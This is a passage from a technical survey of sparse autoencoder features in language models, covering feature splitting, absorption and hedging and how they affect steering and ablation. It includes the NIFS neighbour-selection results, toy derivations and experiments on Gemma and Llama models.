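The pieces in this formula are parallel, which corresponds to a = 0 in the derivation above. Each piece steers the same concept more weakly but no more narrowly, so doubling the steering strength would fully compensate for a half-size piece. When the pieces also have components they don't share, doubling the strength doubles the unwanted movement too.

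Parallel pieces are probably rare, because an SAE is less sparse when two features must fire together to represent what one could. The formula also ignores normalisation. Liu and Deng rescaled the decoder directions to a standard size before computing the scores they report, so βx and x would score the same. They offer the argument as a hypothesis, and the two dictionaries belong to different models, so width is only one of many possible reasons for the gap. Private parts seem a more likely drawback of splitting than parallel pieces.

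### Choosing features by their neighbours

Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, tried to recover the whole group in practice. Their method, NIFS, modifies existing ways of steering with many features at once. Those methods run the model on texts with and without the desired behaviour and score every feature by how much it differs between the two. They keep the k features with the best scores and combine them into one vector:

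v = Σ z̄ᵢdᵢ − Σ z̄ⱼdⱼ

The first sum covers the features that are more active with the desired behaviour, the second covers those more active without it, and z̄ is a feature's average value. Liu and colleagues suspected that feature splitting makes the ranking unreliable. When a concept is split across several features, one might score well while the others score badly, even though they would steer just as effectively.

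They tested four scoring methods. Diffmean compares average feature values, SAIF compares how often features fire, STA requires a difference in both, and SpARE measures how much information a feature's value gives about the behaviour. The models were Gemma 2 2B, with a dictionary of 65,000 features, and Llama 2 7B, with one of 131,000. There were three tasks:

- Knowledge conflicts: the model should answer from a passage that contradicts what it learned in training.
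- Sentiment: the model should continue a film review positively, as graded by GPT-4o-mini.
- Detoxification: the model should continue prompts that tend to draw out toxic text without becoming toxic, as judged by Perspective API, an automatic toxicity scorer.

Liu and colleagues first varied k from 100 to 1,500 in steps of 100. As k increased, success usually rose quickly, then levelled off or fell, and no method improved steadily. Features far down the ranking therefore seem to add little or reduce success.

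Next, they fixed k at 100, kept the top 50 features and drew the other 50 at random from ranks 51 to 150. They did this 32 times, and some of the resulting sets beat the original top 100. This is weak evidence against the ranking, because about half of the draws would beat the original by luck if the features in ranks 51 to 150 were interchangeable. The result does suggest that small differences in score mean little in those ranks.

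Liu and colleagues also trained linear probes for each behaviour and compared the features with the probe directions. Cosine similarity fell steeply from higher-ranked to lower-ranked features, but a few low-ranked features still had high values, and they interpret these features as split features that the ranking missed. However, the probe directions themselves steered Gemma 2 2B poorly. Adding them raised success from 41.1% to 42.4% on knowledge conflicts and from 62.5% to 63.5% on detoxification, while all four SAE methods reached at least 58% and 71% respectively. Similarity to the probe is therefore very unlikely to be what makes a feature effective in that model.

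NIFS itself works as follows:

1. Take the 2k features with the best scores as a pool.
2. Go through the pool from the top. Add each feature to a core set, and add its nearest neighbours in the pool, by cosine similarity of their directions, to a neighbour set.
3. Stop when the two sets together contain k features.
4. Multiply each neighbour's coefficient by its highest cosine with any core feature.

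For example, with k = 100 and four neighbours for each core feature, the method would select 20 core features and 80 neighbours if none overlapped. The pool keeps the selection close to the original ranking, since a sibling at rank 5,000 cannot enter the pool when k is 100. Liu and colleagues found no benefit from a larger pool.

The reweighting in step 4 guards against neighbours that don't belong, but it also reduces the benefit of averaging. For a core feature and four true siblings with pairwise cosines of 0.2, the equally weighted sum has a cosine of 0.75 with the shared direction p. If each sibling gets a fifth of the core feature's weight, the cosine drops to 0.64, compared with 0.45 for the core feature alone.

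### Gains and near-nulls

The table gives the success rates in percent, averaged over five random seeds, before and after adding NIFS.

| Model and task | Diffmean | SAIF | STA | SpARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, knowledge conflicts | 68.49 → 68.57 | 68.93 → 70.72 | 69.97 → 71.16 | 69.71 → 71.34 |
| Llama 2 7B, sentiment | 59.67 → 62.69 | 47.42 → 48.72 | 45.11 → 47.26 | 65.63 → 66.94 |
| Llama 2 7B, detoxification | 80.80 → 85.30 | 73.10 → 74.63 | 72.27 → 74.48 | 76.55 → 77.83 |
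| Gemma 2 2B, knowledge conflicts | 58.47 → 59.66 | 58.87 → 59.54 | 58.91 → 60.04 | 59.79 → 60.09 |
| Gemma 2 2B, sentiment | 46.86 → 47.47 | 47.60 → 48.39 | 49.97 → 50.54 | 44.36 → 46.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B, detoxification | 73.77 → 73.79 | 72.86 → 73.32 | 73.66 → 74.36 | 71.27 → 75.48 |

NIFS did better in all 24 comparisons, and 17 of the differences pass a lenient significance test (p < 0.1), where chance would produce two or three. The improvement is therefore probably real but small, with a median gain of about 1.2 percentage points and two gains below 0.1. NIFS also has an extra setting, the number of neighbours, which Liu and colleagues tuned for each task on validation data. On knowledge conflicts in Gemma 2 2B, none of the NIFS versions matched the 60.34% achieved by adding the average difference in activations, without any SAE.

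The largest gain, from 80.80 to 85.30, calls for some caution because meaningless output counts as non-toxic. With more than 100 features, Diffmean made Llama 2 7B collapse into such output on this task, so Liu and colleagues used k = 100 there. Adding NIFS barely changed the fluency score (3.83 to 3.84), so there is no sign that the extra 4.5 points came from collapse.

Results for the larger Gemma 3 12B were similar. Scores improved in eleven of twelve comparisons, mostly by about a point or less, while SpARE's sentiment score fell from 67.18 to 67.01.

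### Whether splitting explains the gains

A control experiment gives the best evidence that similarity matters. On detoxification with Gemma 2 2B, Liu and colleagues kept the core features but replaced the neighbours with random features from the pool. Success was 2 to 6 points lower than with NIFS, and lower than with the plain ranking. Using ten times as many features didn't help either. The size of the effect on this task is uncertain, because the baselines were lower than in the main experiment and the gain for Diffmean was 1.65 points, compared with 0.02 in the main experiment.

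Similar directions can help for reasons other than splitting, such as by making the steering vector longer. The sum of five directions of length 1 has a length of 2.24 if they are at right angles, but 3 if their pairwise cosines are 0.2. A set of similar features could therefore have a stronger effect at the same nominal strength. Reweighting offsets some of this, but the study reports no comparison at equal vector length.

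The neighbours that NIFS chose are also a mixed lot. Liu and colleagues list ten of them for detoxification in Gemma 2 2B, two for each of the top five Diffmean features:

| Core feature | Neighbour | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Differing perspectives in relationships | Women's health issues in the workplace | 0.536 |
| Medical test results | Punctuation that marks pauses or changes of tone | 0.442 |
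| Differing perspectives in relationships | Technical errors in programming | 0.441 |
| Vulgar sexual expressions | Frustration or dissatisfaction | 0.278 |
| Vulgar sexual expressions | Profanity and strong negative emotions | 0.237 |
| Art and personal expression | Emoticons and expressions of emotion | 0.222 |
| Medical test results | Names of notable figures | 0.215 |
| Frustration or anger | Profanity and strong negative emotions | 0.201 |
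| Frustration or anger | Strong negative reactions to people or ideas | 0.192 |
| Art and personal expression | Surprise or disbelief | 0.179 |

The two features in each of the three closest pairs appear largely unrelated, judging by their automatic descriptions, which can be wrong. The pairs that do look like parts of one concept, such as anger and profanity, have cosine similarities of around 0.2.

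Six of the ten cosines fall below 0.24, a level that Liu and colleagues expect random directions almost never to exceed, even across billions of pairs. For a single pair of random directions in Gemma 2 2B, a cosine of 0.2 would be nearly ten standard deviations from zero. Low values are also compatible with splitting. In the derivation above, siblings with a cosine of 0.2 each have a cosine of 0.45 with their parent, just above the 0.4 threshold that Leask and colleagues used for refinements in Gemma Scope. But decoder directions are not random, and they can share a component for reasons unrelated to a common parent.

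Liu and colleagues used a single dictionary width for each model, so they never observed a broad feature splitting into the features they combined. Their results also cannot show that steering with a group is more precise, in the sense of causing fewer unintended changes. On sentiment and detoxification they measured fluency, which moved by less than 0.1 when they added NIFS, but a model could stay fluent while its facts, topic or style changed. On knowledge conflicts they measured only success.

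A direct test would start with a broad feature in a narrow dictionary and use stitching to find its refinements in a wider dictionary for the same model. One could then steer with the broad feature, with a single refinement and with the mean of all the refinements, at equal vector length, and count the changes outside the target concept. If the geometry holds, the mean should have nearly the same effect as the broad feature, and the single refinement should cause more changes outside the target concept for the same movement along p.

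## Adding, clamping and removing a feature after absorption

The "starts with S" feature does not activate on "short" but can still write the S direction, so absorption should interfere with zeroing and clamping that feature more than with adding it. Simple arithmetic gives the result of each intervention for a parent feature and a child feature that has absorbed it, but experiments on real models have tested only some of these results.

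### Six interventions on a parent and its child

Let p and c again be the directions of the parent and the child. Under full absorption, the parent's feature writes p but fires only when the child is absent, and the child's feature writes p + c. Each feature has the value 1 when it fires. The table gives the activation after each intervention.

| Intervention | Neither concept (0) | Parent alone (p) | Both (p + c) | Evidence |
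|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add α of parent's feature | αp | (1 + α)p | (1 + α)p + c | Derived |
| Add α of child's feature | αp + αc | (1 + α)p + αc | (1 + α)(p + c) | Derived |
| Clamp parent's feature to v | vp | vp | (1 + v)p + c | Derived |
| Clamp child's feature to v | v(p + c) | (1 + v)p + vc | v(p + c) | Derived |
| Zero parent's feature | 0 | 0 | p + c | True by definition |
| Zero child's feature | 0 | p | 0 | Derived; loss of the parent measured for "short" |

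Adding the parent's feature changes every token's activation by the same vector, but adding the child's feature also adds the parent's direction, even on text that contains neither concept.

Clamping the parent's feature to v produces the wrong amount of the parent direction only on absorbed tokens. The feature is zero there, so the clamp adds the full v to the one unit that the child's feature already supplies. Clamping to 1, the feature's natural value, leaves tokens with the parent alone unchanged but gives absorbed tokens twice the normal amount. At v = 10 the same error matters much less, because tokens with the parent alone get 10 units and absorbed tokens get 11.

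Zeroing the parent's feature removes the parent concept everywhere except on absorbed tokens, and zeroing the child's feature removes both concepts. Neither intervention removes the parent concept from an absorbed token such as "short" without also removing the child concept.

Partial absorption gives intermediate results. If the child's feature has absorbed a share δ of the parent, zeroing the parent's feature on a token with both concepts leaves δp + c, and zeroing the child's feature leaves (1 − δ)p. In the toy run where the parent's strength varied, zeroing the parent's feature on a token with both concepts at strength 1 would have removed only 22% of the parent.

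One way to remove the parent from every token is to leave the encoder out and subtract whatever the activation contains along p:

h′ = h − (h·p)p

This turns p + c into c and p into 0, and doesn't change activations on text with neither concept. In a real model, it would also remove part of any other concept whose direction overlaps with p. Subtracting a fixed amount of p also affects tokens where the parent feature is absorbed, but it makes the activation negative along p wherever the parent concept is absent.

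### What the numbers for "short" imply

At their natural activation values, feature 1085 (the "short" feature) and feature 6510 (the main S feature) add similar amounts of the S direction. Feature 1085 has a lower cosine with the S probe (0.12, against roughly 0.6 for feature 6510), but it activates more strongly, which makes up the difference. The amount of S a researcher adds by steering with "short" therefore depends on the strength they choose.

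The table compares two conventions. Its unit is the usual value of feature 6510 on an S word. Every decoder direction in this dictionary has length 1.

| Strength | Feature | Total push | Along S | At right angles to S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same α for both | 6510 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Same α for both | 1085 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.99 |
| Twice the natural value | 6510 | 2 | 1.20 | 1.60 |
| Twice the natural value | 1085 | 10 | 1.20 | 9.93 |

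At equal α, the "short" feature pushes a fifth as far along S as the main feature. When the strength is a multiple of each feature's own activation, as in many steering studies, the two push equally far along S. Steering with "short" at twice its natural value then adds as much "starts with S" as steering with the main feature at twice its own. These figures use natural values rather than maximum activations, whose ratio could differ from five.

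The S component is still a small part of what steering with feature 1085 adds, and in ordinary prose the meaning of "short" would probably outweigh it. It could matter in a task that depends on spelling. Chanin and colleagues removed the probe's direction from feature 1085 before zeroing it. Although no one seems to have tried it, the same edit should work for steering, because the remaining vector keeps more than 99% of its length and has no component along the probe.

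### Tests on real models

Chanin and colleagues also combined zeroing and clamping to try to change the first letter that Gemma 2 2B gives for a word. They zeroed the main feature for the true letter and set the feature for a random new letter to its average value on words that begin with that letter. In the best dictionaries for layers 7 to 9, this shifted substantial probability to the new letter on average, but the effect ranged from a complete switch for some words to no change for others.

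Absorption would explain part of this. If the target is "short" and the new letter is T, feature 6510 is already inactive, so zeroing it does nothing. The edited activation then contains S and T at similar strengths, and the model could favor either letter. On an S word without absorption, T replaces S cleanly. But Chanin and colleagues did not separate absorbed words from the rest, and a word that doesn't change at all is a worse failure than this arithmetic predicts.

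Two patterns fit this explanation. Edits worked better with 16,000 features than with 65,000, and absorption is more common in the wider dictionaries. Edits also worked best at an L0 of about 75 to 150, although the features in this part of the model classified letters best at an L0 of 25 to 50. This is likely because every test word begins with the letter to be removed, so firing on other letters doesn't affect the result, but each missed word is a failed removal. Features miss fewer words at high L0.

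Zeroing the absorbing features as well would take a lot of work. Zhang, Lin and colleagues counted 7,067 of them in 31 SAEs for the first-letter task, or about 228 per SAE, and each accounted for only about 1% of the tokens that the parent's feature missed. Zeroing the "st" feature to remove S would also change "estanding", which doesn't start with S.

No published experiment appears to have steered with features already identified as absorbing and measured how much of the parent appears in the output. The closest work is by Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, who found that parent and child directions in Pythia-160m had comparable causal effects. The effect therefore came from the space that a family of concepts shares, not from a single parent feature. This is expected if the children's directions contain much of the parent. But in the paper's version of absorption, the children lose their separate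 features, so the test does not isolate a feature like 1085.

Zeroing a feature and adding it can give completely different results. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) showed this in a toy model, although absorption was not the cause. The model represented 32 concepts in 8 dimensions, and some pairs of concepts ended up in opposite directions. The SAE used one feature for each such pair. Since a feature's value cannot be negative, the feature fired for one concept and never for the other.

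Zeroing the feature had exactly zero effect on the concept on its silent side. Steering against the feature's decoder direction raised that concept's output by 143 to 310 times the average change in the other outputs. This happened in all five cases that Bal found, across two SAEs from one training run. The evidence from a language model is thin. In GPT-2 small, only 7 of 83 concepts had a feature that matched well enough to test, and one of those seven features never fired on its concept.

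### Editing names in GPT-2 small

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) ran an early controlled test of editing with SAE features in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*. They used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Mary". They described each sentence by three attributes: the name that occurs once, the name that occurs twice, and which of the two comes first.

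Because the attributes are known, Makelov and colleagues could build a reference dictionary from labels. The vector for a value of an attribute, such as "the repeated name is John", is the average activation over sentences with that value, minus the average over all sentences. Writing u for these vectors, changing a value from v to w takes one subtraction and one addition:

h′ = h − u(v) + u(w)

To judge an edit, they compared the edited model's answer with the answer it gave when they instead copied in the activation from a sentence that really had the new value. The two answers agreed more than 80% of the time.

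For the SAEs, a greedy search chose up to k features to remove from the original activation or add from the new one, to bring the result as close as possible to the activation of the new sentence. SAEs trained only on this kind of sentence could change the order of the names with 2 to 6 features, but had little success changing the name that occurs once. SAEs trained on general web text often needed 32 or more features, and the edits sometimes discarded nearly everything the SAE had reconstructed. These web-text SAEs did about as well as SAEs trained on the task whose decoder directions were random and frozen.

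The search chose features separately for each sentence, so it could pick an absorbing feature wherever the usual one did not fire. Individual features failing to fire therefore cannot fully explain the poor results. The dictionaries must also have spread the attributes over many features or mixed them with other content. However, Makelov and colleagues did not tune their SAEs thoroughly, and the search minimised the distance between activations rather than the error in the model's answer.

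Makelov and colleagues also found two problems that affect steering differently from absorption. The first, feature occlusion, occurs when a slightly stronger concept prevents the SAE from learning a weaker one. The weaker concept may then have no feature to add or zero, whereas an absorbed parent feature still has a usable decoder direction. In one attention head that used both a name that occurs once and a repeated name, removing either had a similar effect on the model's answer. Yet across a wide range of dictionary sizes and sparsity penalties, the SAEs learned many features for the name that occurs once and few for the repeated name, whose vectors were slightly shorter. When the researchers subtracted part of the stronger name's vectors from the activations before training, the SAEs found more features for the weaker name, and the number kept rising as they subtracted more.

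The SAEs over-split the order of the names, which has only two values. They often used ten or more features for it, each firing on a small group of sentences with no clear meaning in common. If ten such features divided the sentences with one value equally and without overlap, zeroing one feature would affect a tenth of those sentences. SAEs with other random seeds or other training data found similar features more often than expected by chance, so overfitting is not the only cause. In a toy model with two clusters of activations, an SAE with many randomly chosen features can reach a lower loss than an ideal SAE with one feature per cluster. This holds for any weight of the sparsity penalty, even with unlimited data.

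### Steering features that ablation misses

Problems like these led Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) to choose steering over ablation in *Many Are My Names*. They wanted to know which features distinguish a chatbot's default voice, the Assistant, from the characters it plays. In a preliminary check, zeroing a single feature rarely changed the behaviour they knew it was tied to. They say this happens because other features can carry the same content when a concept is split or partly redundant, and because the model can recover the content from other tokens. Absorption would be a third reason, since the feature may already be at zero on the tokens where it seems to matter.

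The study used Gemma 3 4B with dictionaries of 65,000 features at three layers. Danilov and colleagues collected 42,500 responses in which the model answered as itself, played one of four characters (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog), or wrote a story. They looked for features at the tokens between turns and at the words "you" and "I". A feature at a token between turns had to fire in at least 40% of the samples. They set the threshold this low because they assumed that a concept splits into about 2.5 features, each firing on 1/2.5 of the relevant cases.

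They then steered with each remaining feature at plus and minus twice its peak activation, on every token. They sampled three outputs for each of 12 prompts with each sign, which gave 72 outputs per feature. A language model described the effects, and its judgments of which outputs showed an effect matched a human annotator's 92% of the time. The outputs were divided into six groups of 12, each with one type of prompt and one sign. A feature stayed in the study if its effect appeared in at least 10 of the 12 outputs in each of two or more groups.

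Some effects were easy to see. Steering with a feature for body parts made the model introduce itself as part of a torso, and turned an elven librarian into an archivist of the "Upper Torse". Adding feature 133, in the earliest of the three layers, made writing more literary. Subtracting it made a character sound like the Assistant, often with an opening such as "Okay, here's a short story". This also worked in an ordinary chat where a user had jokingly called the model a wise digital oracle. The original reply began with a stage direction about digital spectacles, while the steered reply simply offered to help.

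A visible and consistent effect is weak evidence on its own. Danilov and colleagues ran the same steering test on 50 random directions per layer, at similar strengths, and 36, 30 and 20 of them passed at the three layers. The kind of effect is more informative. Between 69% and 85% of the random directions that passed had no distinct effect across the groups, compared with 21% to 26% of the features. None of these random directions made the model behave like the Assistant.

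The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) draws the same distinction between ablation, which tests whether a behaviour needs a feature, and steering, which tests whether the feature's direction can produce the behaviour in a given context. Steering may bypass the computation that normally activates the feature. In the persona study, steering could differ greatly from normal activation. One feature that normally fires on 1% to 3% of tokens received twice its peak activation on every token. Negative steering also differs from removing a feature. Subtracting twice the peak activation takes a feature at its peak to minus its peak, and an inactive feature to minus twice its peak.

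Steering also cannot show which part of a decoder direction caused the effect. Steering with a child feature that has absorbed its parent would add both at twice their natural strength, and a judge reading the output could credit the child with the parent's effect. Feature 220 in the persona study may be an example. It makes characters describe themselves in terms that suggest an AI, but adding it moved the model's activations towards the characters and away from the Assistant. Danilov and colleagues attribute this to its cosine of 0.48 with feature 696, which makes writing more narrative. They did not remove the shared component and steer again, as Chanin and colleagues did for zeroing with feature 1085, so this explanation is untested.

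Ablation can still work when features are redundant if researchers zero all the relevant ones together. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), zeroing nine selected features cut accuracy on an in-context learning task from 100% to 18.4%. Zeroing nine other features with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. Finding the whole group is difficult. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes redundant features that have closely aligned decoder directions but fire in largely separate places. A search for similar decoder directions could find those, but it would probably miss an absorbing feature like 1085, which is only weakly aligned with the S probe.

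## How small dictionaries mix correlated concepts

Absorption gets worse as a dictionary gets wider, but a narrow dictionary isn't necessarily safer for steering, because it is more prone to feature hedging. Chanin and colleagues show in *Feature Hedging* that when a concept has no feature of its own, training mixes part of it into the features for concepts that tend to occur with it.

### One feature for two concepts

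The smallest example is an SAE with a single feature, trained on data with two concepts, p and c, whose directions are orthogonal unit vectors. p occurs in a quarter of the activations, and c occurs in a fifth of those and nowhere else. The parent and child in the absorption toy model had the same frequencies, but there each concept could have its own feature.

Ideally, the one feature would read and write only p. After training, its encoder and decoder directions each contained about a quarter as much of c as of p.

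A short derivation gives the size of this tilt. Suppose the feature reads and writes along a single direction at an angle θ from p:

d = cos θ · p + sin θ · c

It rebuilds an activation x as (d·x)d, which leaves a squared error of ‖x‖² − (d·x)². This equals sin²θ when p occurs alone and 1 − sin 2θ when both concepts occur. As before, let r be the probability of the parent alone and q the probability of both. The average error is then

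r sin²θ + q(1 − sin 2θ) ≈ q − 2qθ + rθ² for small θ

The saving grows in proportion to θ, but the cost grows only with θ². Some tilt therefore lowers the error whenever the child occurs at all, however rarely. The error is lowest where

tan 2θ = 2q / r

This is equivalent to a quadratic equation that Chanin and colleagues gave in an earlier post on the same work. With r = 0.20 and q = 0.05, the angle is about 13° and the direction is 0.97p + 0.23c, close to what the trained SAE learned. The table compares the squared errors.

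| Concepts present | Probability | Feature writes p | Feature writes 0.97p + 0.23c |
|---|---|---|---|
| p alone | 0.20 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.05 | 1 | 0.55 |
| Neither | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.050 | 0.038 |

The tilted feature is slightly wrong on every activation that contains p, but it avoids the largest errors. The tilt grows as the child becomes more common. If both concepts occur together 30% of the time and p occurs alone 10% of the time, the tilt is about 40°, and the feature adds almost equal amounts of each concept.

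Squaring the error makes the penalty for a small tilt very small. With the unsquared error, a small tilt adds about rθ to the loss and removes about qθ, so training can settle on pure p as long as the parent occurs alone more often than with the child. Chanin and colleagues therefore tried "snap loss", which starts with the squared error and switches to the unsquared one partway through training. It removed hedging from the one-feature models, but it failed in a model with 14 children where the parent never occurred alone, and it made no clear difference to SAEs trained on a real language model. They concluded that hedging in real SAEs is probably either very large or too small to notice, which leaves its practical importance unresolved.

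### Correlation is enough

Chanin and colleagues repeated the experiment, changing only how often the second concept occurred with and without the first.

| Relationship | Second concept when first is present | Second concept when first is absent | What the feature picked up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | Nothing |
| Parent and child | 20% | 0% | Some of the second concept |
| Positive correlation | 20% | 10% | Some of the second concept, but only at a low sparsity penalty |
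| Negative correlation | 10% | 20% | A negative amount of the second concept |

A higher sparsity penalty helped only with the positive correlation. In that case, an encoder that includes some of the second concept also fires when that concept occurs alone, and a higher penalty increases the loss from those extra firings. A child concept never occurs without its parent, so including it adds no firings, and neither does including a negative component.

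For hierarchies, Dorrell reaches the same result without assuming any particular encoder. If an optimal dictionary has a "dog" feature but no "labrador" feature, the "dog" feature must include some of the labrador direction, even if the two directions are at right angles and the loss includes a sparsity penalty.

### Hedging and absorption compared

| | Hedging | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Reconstruction error | Pressure for sparsity |
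| Part affected | The feature's encoder and decoder, in the same way | The parent's encoder and the child's decoder |
| Relationship needed | Any correlation, positive or negative | A hierarchy, or something close to one |
| Effect of more width | Less hedging | More absorption |

With a second feature, the toy SAE recovers both concepts exactly if they are only correlated, even at the low penalty that previously caused hedging. If they are parent and child, absorption replaces hedging.

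Hedging adds a positive component of the child feature to the parent latent's encoder, and absorption adds a negative one. The small inner dictionaries of Matryoshka SAEs also hedge, but weighting their losses might make the two effects cancel.

### Watching features change as a dictionary grows

Nobody knows the true concepts in a language model, so researchers cannot measure hedging by comparing features with them. But if hedging has occurred, the older features should change when a larger dictionary gives a concept its own feature. They should lose the part of that concept they had mixed in, which should change their decoder directions. Under absorption, only the older features' encoders should change.

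In their earlier post, Chanin and colleagues tested this on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They started with 64 features and added 64 at a time until they had 512, training every size on the same 600 million tokens in total. About 40% to 50% of the change in the older decoder directions lay in the space spanned by the 64 newest ones, compared with about 2% for 64 random directions. The share fell as the dictionary grew.

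For the paper, they turned this into a score called the hedging degree:

1. Train an SAE on 250 million tokens.
2. Make two versions, one with 64 extra features and one without, and train both on another 250 million tokens.
3. Take the difference between each original feature's decoder direction in the two versions.
4. Measure how much of that difference lies in the space of the new features, subtract the figure for 64 random directions, and average over the original features.

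The second version controls for changes that come from more training alone. Across widths from 128 to 65,536 features, the hedging degree was far higher at 4,096 and below, but it never reached zero. Layer had little effect, and L0 mattered much less than width, although one type of SAE showed more hedging when L0 was very low.

The score is better for comparing dictionaries than for measuring how much of a given feature is contamination. It rises with the number of features added until that number reaches about 250. Random directions are also a weak baseline, because activations vary much more along some directions than others. Two sets of vectors learned from the same activations would probably overlap more than random ones do, even without hedging.

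Chanin and colleagues added one feature to a dictionary of 8,192 features for the same layer. The new feature, number 8192, fired on references to CSS stylesheets, which control how a web page looks. Of the existing features, feature 3094 lost the most of this new direction. It fires on "rel", an HTML attribute that specifies how a linked file relates to the page. Web pages use "rel" mostly for stylesheets but also for icons and other files. The "rel" feature had apparently included some of the stylesheet direction until stylesheets got their own feature. This fits the toy model well, but it is one example, and Chanin and colleagues picked out feature 3094 because it had changed the most.

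Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, worked on a larger scale, training SAEs with 4,096 features on artificial data containing 16,384 known concepts. When they strengthened the correlations between concepts, the SAEs explained more of the variance but their features became worse at detecting individual concepts, as hedging predicts. The drop in detection was small, however, and the data had only simple, random correlations, which may not resemble those in language.

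### Too few active features have a similar effect

Correlated concepts can also mix in a dictionary that is wide enough, if too few of its features can be active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained SAEs with five features on data with five concepts, of which two were present on average. The first concept was correlated with each of the other four. At an L0 of 2, the SAE learned all five correctly. At an L0 of 1.8, the features for the other four concepts each picked up some of the first concept, positive or negative depending on the correlation. Training moved this SAE away from the correct solution, where it had started.

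In a larger version with 50 concepts and an average of 11 present, an SAE with an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73. The correct dictionary, restricted to the same L0, had an error of 4.88. Choosing the dictionary with the lower error would therefore mean choosing the one with mixed features.

The effects of the two shortages add up. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave an SAE only 25 features for 50 concepts, its features were cleanest at an L0 near 7.6, which matches the average number of the 25 most common concepts present in an input. Even at that L0, the features contained parts of the concepts that had no feature of their own. The best L0 is therefore lower for a narrower dictionary, so comparing two widths at the same L0 can put one of them at a disadvantage.

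In SAEs with 32,768 features for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, features detected concepts best at an L0 of around 200, averaged over more than 100 tasks. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. First-letter features in Gemma Scope did best at an L0 of 25 to 100, so the best value probably depends on the concepts and the SAE.

In a reply under *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, a post on the same problem, the post's author expects wider dictionaries to learn cleaner features but suffer much more absorption. The author sees no such trade-off in setting the right L0 for a given width.

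### What a tilted direction does in steering

The toy numbers show how hedging should affect steering. The table compares the hedged feature, which writes 0.97p + 0.23c, with a parent's feature under full absorption. For each feature, it lists the push from adding it at strength α and what remains of the activation after zeroing it.

| Intervention | Hedged feature | Absorbed parent's feature |
|---|---|---|
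| Add | 0.97αp + 0.23αc | αp |
| Zero where p occurs alone | 0.05p − 0.22c | 0 |
| Zero where both occur | −0.17p + 0.72c | p + c |

The hedged feature has better coverage for removing a concept because it fires on every instance of p, with or without the child. Zeroing it removes all of p, or slightly too much, but also removes more than a quarter of the child, and it subtracts some of the child's direction even where the child is absent. Zeroing the absorbed feature leaves the child intact but doesn't remove p wherever the child occurs.

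The wider dictionary is better for adding a concept. Its feature for the parent concept adds only the parent direction p, even though its encoder misses some tokens where the parent is present. The smaller dictionary's hedged feature also pushes towards the child concept on every token, and raising the steering strength increases both parts by the same factor.

One correlate does little harm here, since the hedged direction still has a cosine of 0.97 with p. But a feature in a small dictionary probably has many correlates. If 25 of them each added a component one-fifth as long as the main concept's, all at right angles to p and to each other, the cosine would fall to 0.71, and half of the squared length of the push would be along other concepts.

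Some of these combinations may not correspond to anything the model represents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that a mixed feature can push a token towards "dog", "cat", "bird" and "fish" at once, which no ordinary token represents. They also describe a "French poetry" feature that contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter". Adding that feature would subtract some of the "Harry Potter" direction, and the opposite of a concept's direction may not represent anything.

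These effects on steering are all inferred. Chanin and colleagues called harm to steering "likely", and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspected that mixing helps explain the poor results on AxBench, but neither group steered a language model in its experiments. The closest measurement is Duan's comparison of steering with dictionaries of 32,000 and 128,000 features, but both are much wider than the dictionaries in which hedging was strongest.

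A dictionary with fewer working features can still steer better than one with more. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), a penalty on the size of the SAE's weights made about 90% of the features collapse, yet the steering success rate roughly doubled. The researchers attribute this to the penalty removing redundant and rarely used directions that would have interfered with steering. They did not measure hedging, so the remaining features could have mixed more concepts and still steered better for other reasons.

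One could test this inference directly on the stylesheet example by steering with the "rel" feature from the original dictionary and from the extended one, at equal strength, and counting how often stylesheets appear in the model's HTML. If hedging matters for steering, the feature from the original dictionary should produce more stylesheets.

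## Two comparisons of dictionary width on the same model

Two studies from 2026 each steered one model with dictionaries of two widths. Duan used dictionaries of about 32,000 and 128,000 features for Llama 3.1 8B and measured side effects at a fixed strength. Khan, Channawar and colleagues, in *Look Before You Steer*, used dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features for Gemma 2 2B and measured the strength needed for a fixed effect. Both studies compared widths to check a different finding, so neither settles which width steers more precisely. They do test whether side effects and steering strength change with width as splitting and hedging would suggest.

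### Llama 3.1 8B with 32,000 and 128,000 features

The Llama dictionaries come from the public set described in *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024). Both widths have about 50 active features per token (L0), so a difference in L0 cannot explain a difference between them. Equal L0 may still favour one width, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that narrower dictionaries do best at a lower L0.

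Duan tested 300 features from each dictionary, keeping the layers, text, number of passages and strength the same. In each test, Duan added the feature's decoder direction, with a strength of 1, to the layer 16 activation at the last token of a 48-token Wikipedia passage. Duan then recorded how the logits changed and used a second SAE at layer 20 to identify which later features had changed. The passages for each feature included some where it fired strongly, some chosen at random, and some where it fired weakly or not at all.

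Stability is again the average absolute cosine similarity between the change in the logits in each passage and the average change. Collateral is the average number of later features that change by more than 0.05, and effect is the average length of the change in the logits. Collateral per unit effect is collateral divided by effect.

The later features are a fixed set of 1,024 features that are often active at layer 20. If a push had two unrelated effects of equal size, each in half of the passages, its stability would be 0.71. With 25 unrelated effects, each in an equal share of the passages, the stability would be 0.2, which is close to what Duan found in Llama.

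The collateral count includes every panel feature that moves, even those that track the intended concept. Steering with a perfect San Francisco feature should move later features about San Francisco, and these would be counted as collateral. The count therefore reflects how widely the effects of steering spread more than how much of the effect is unintended.

### Why a direction should predict its side effects

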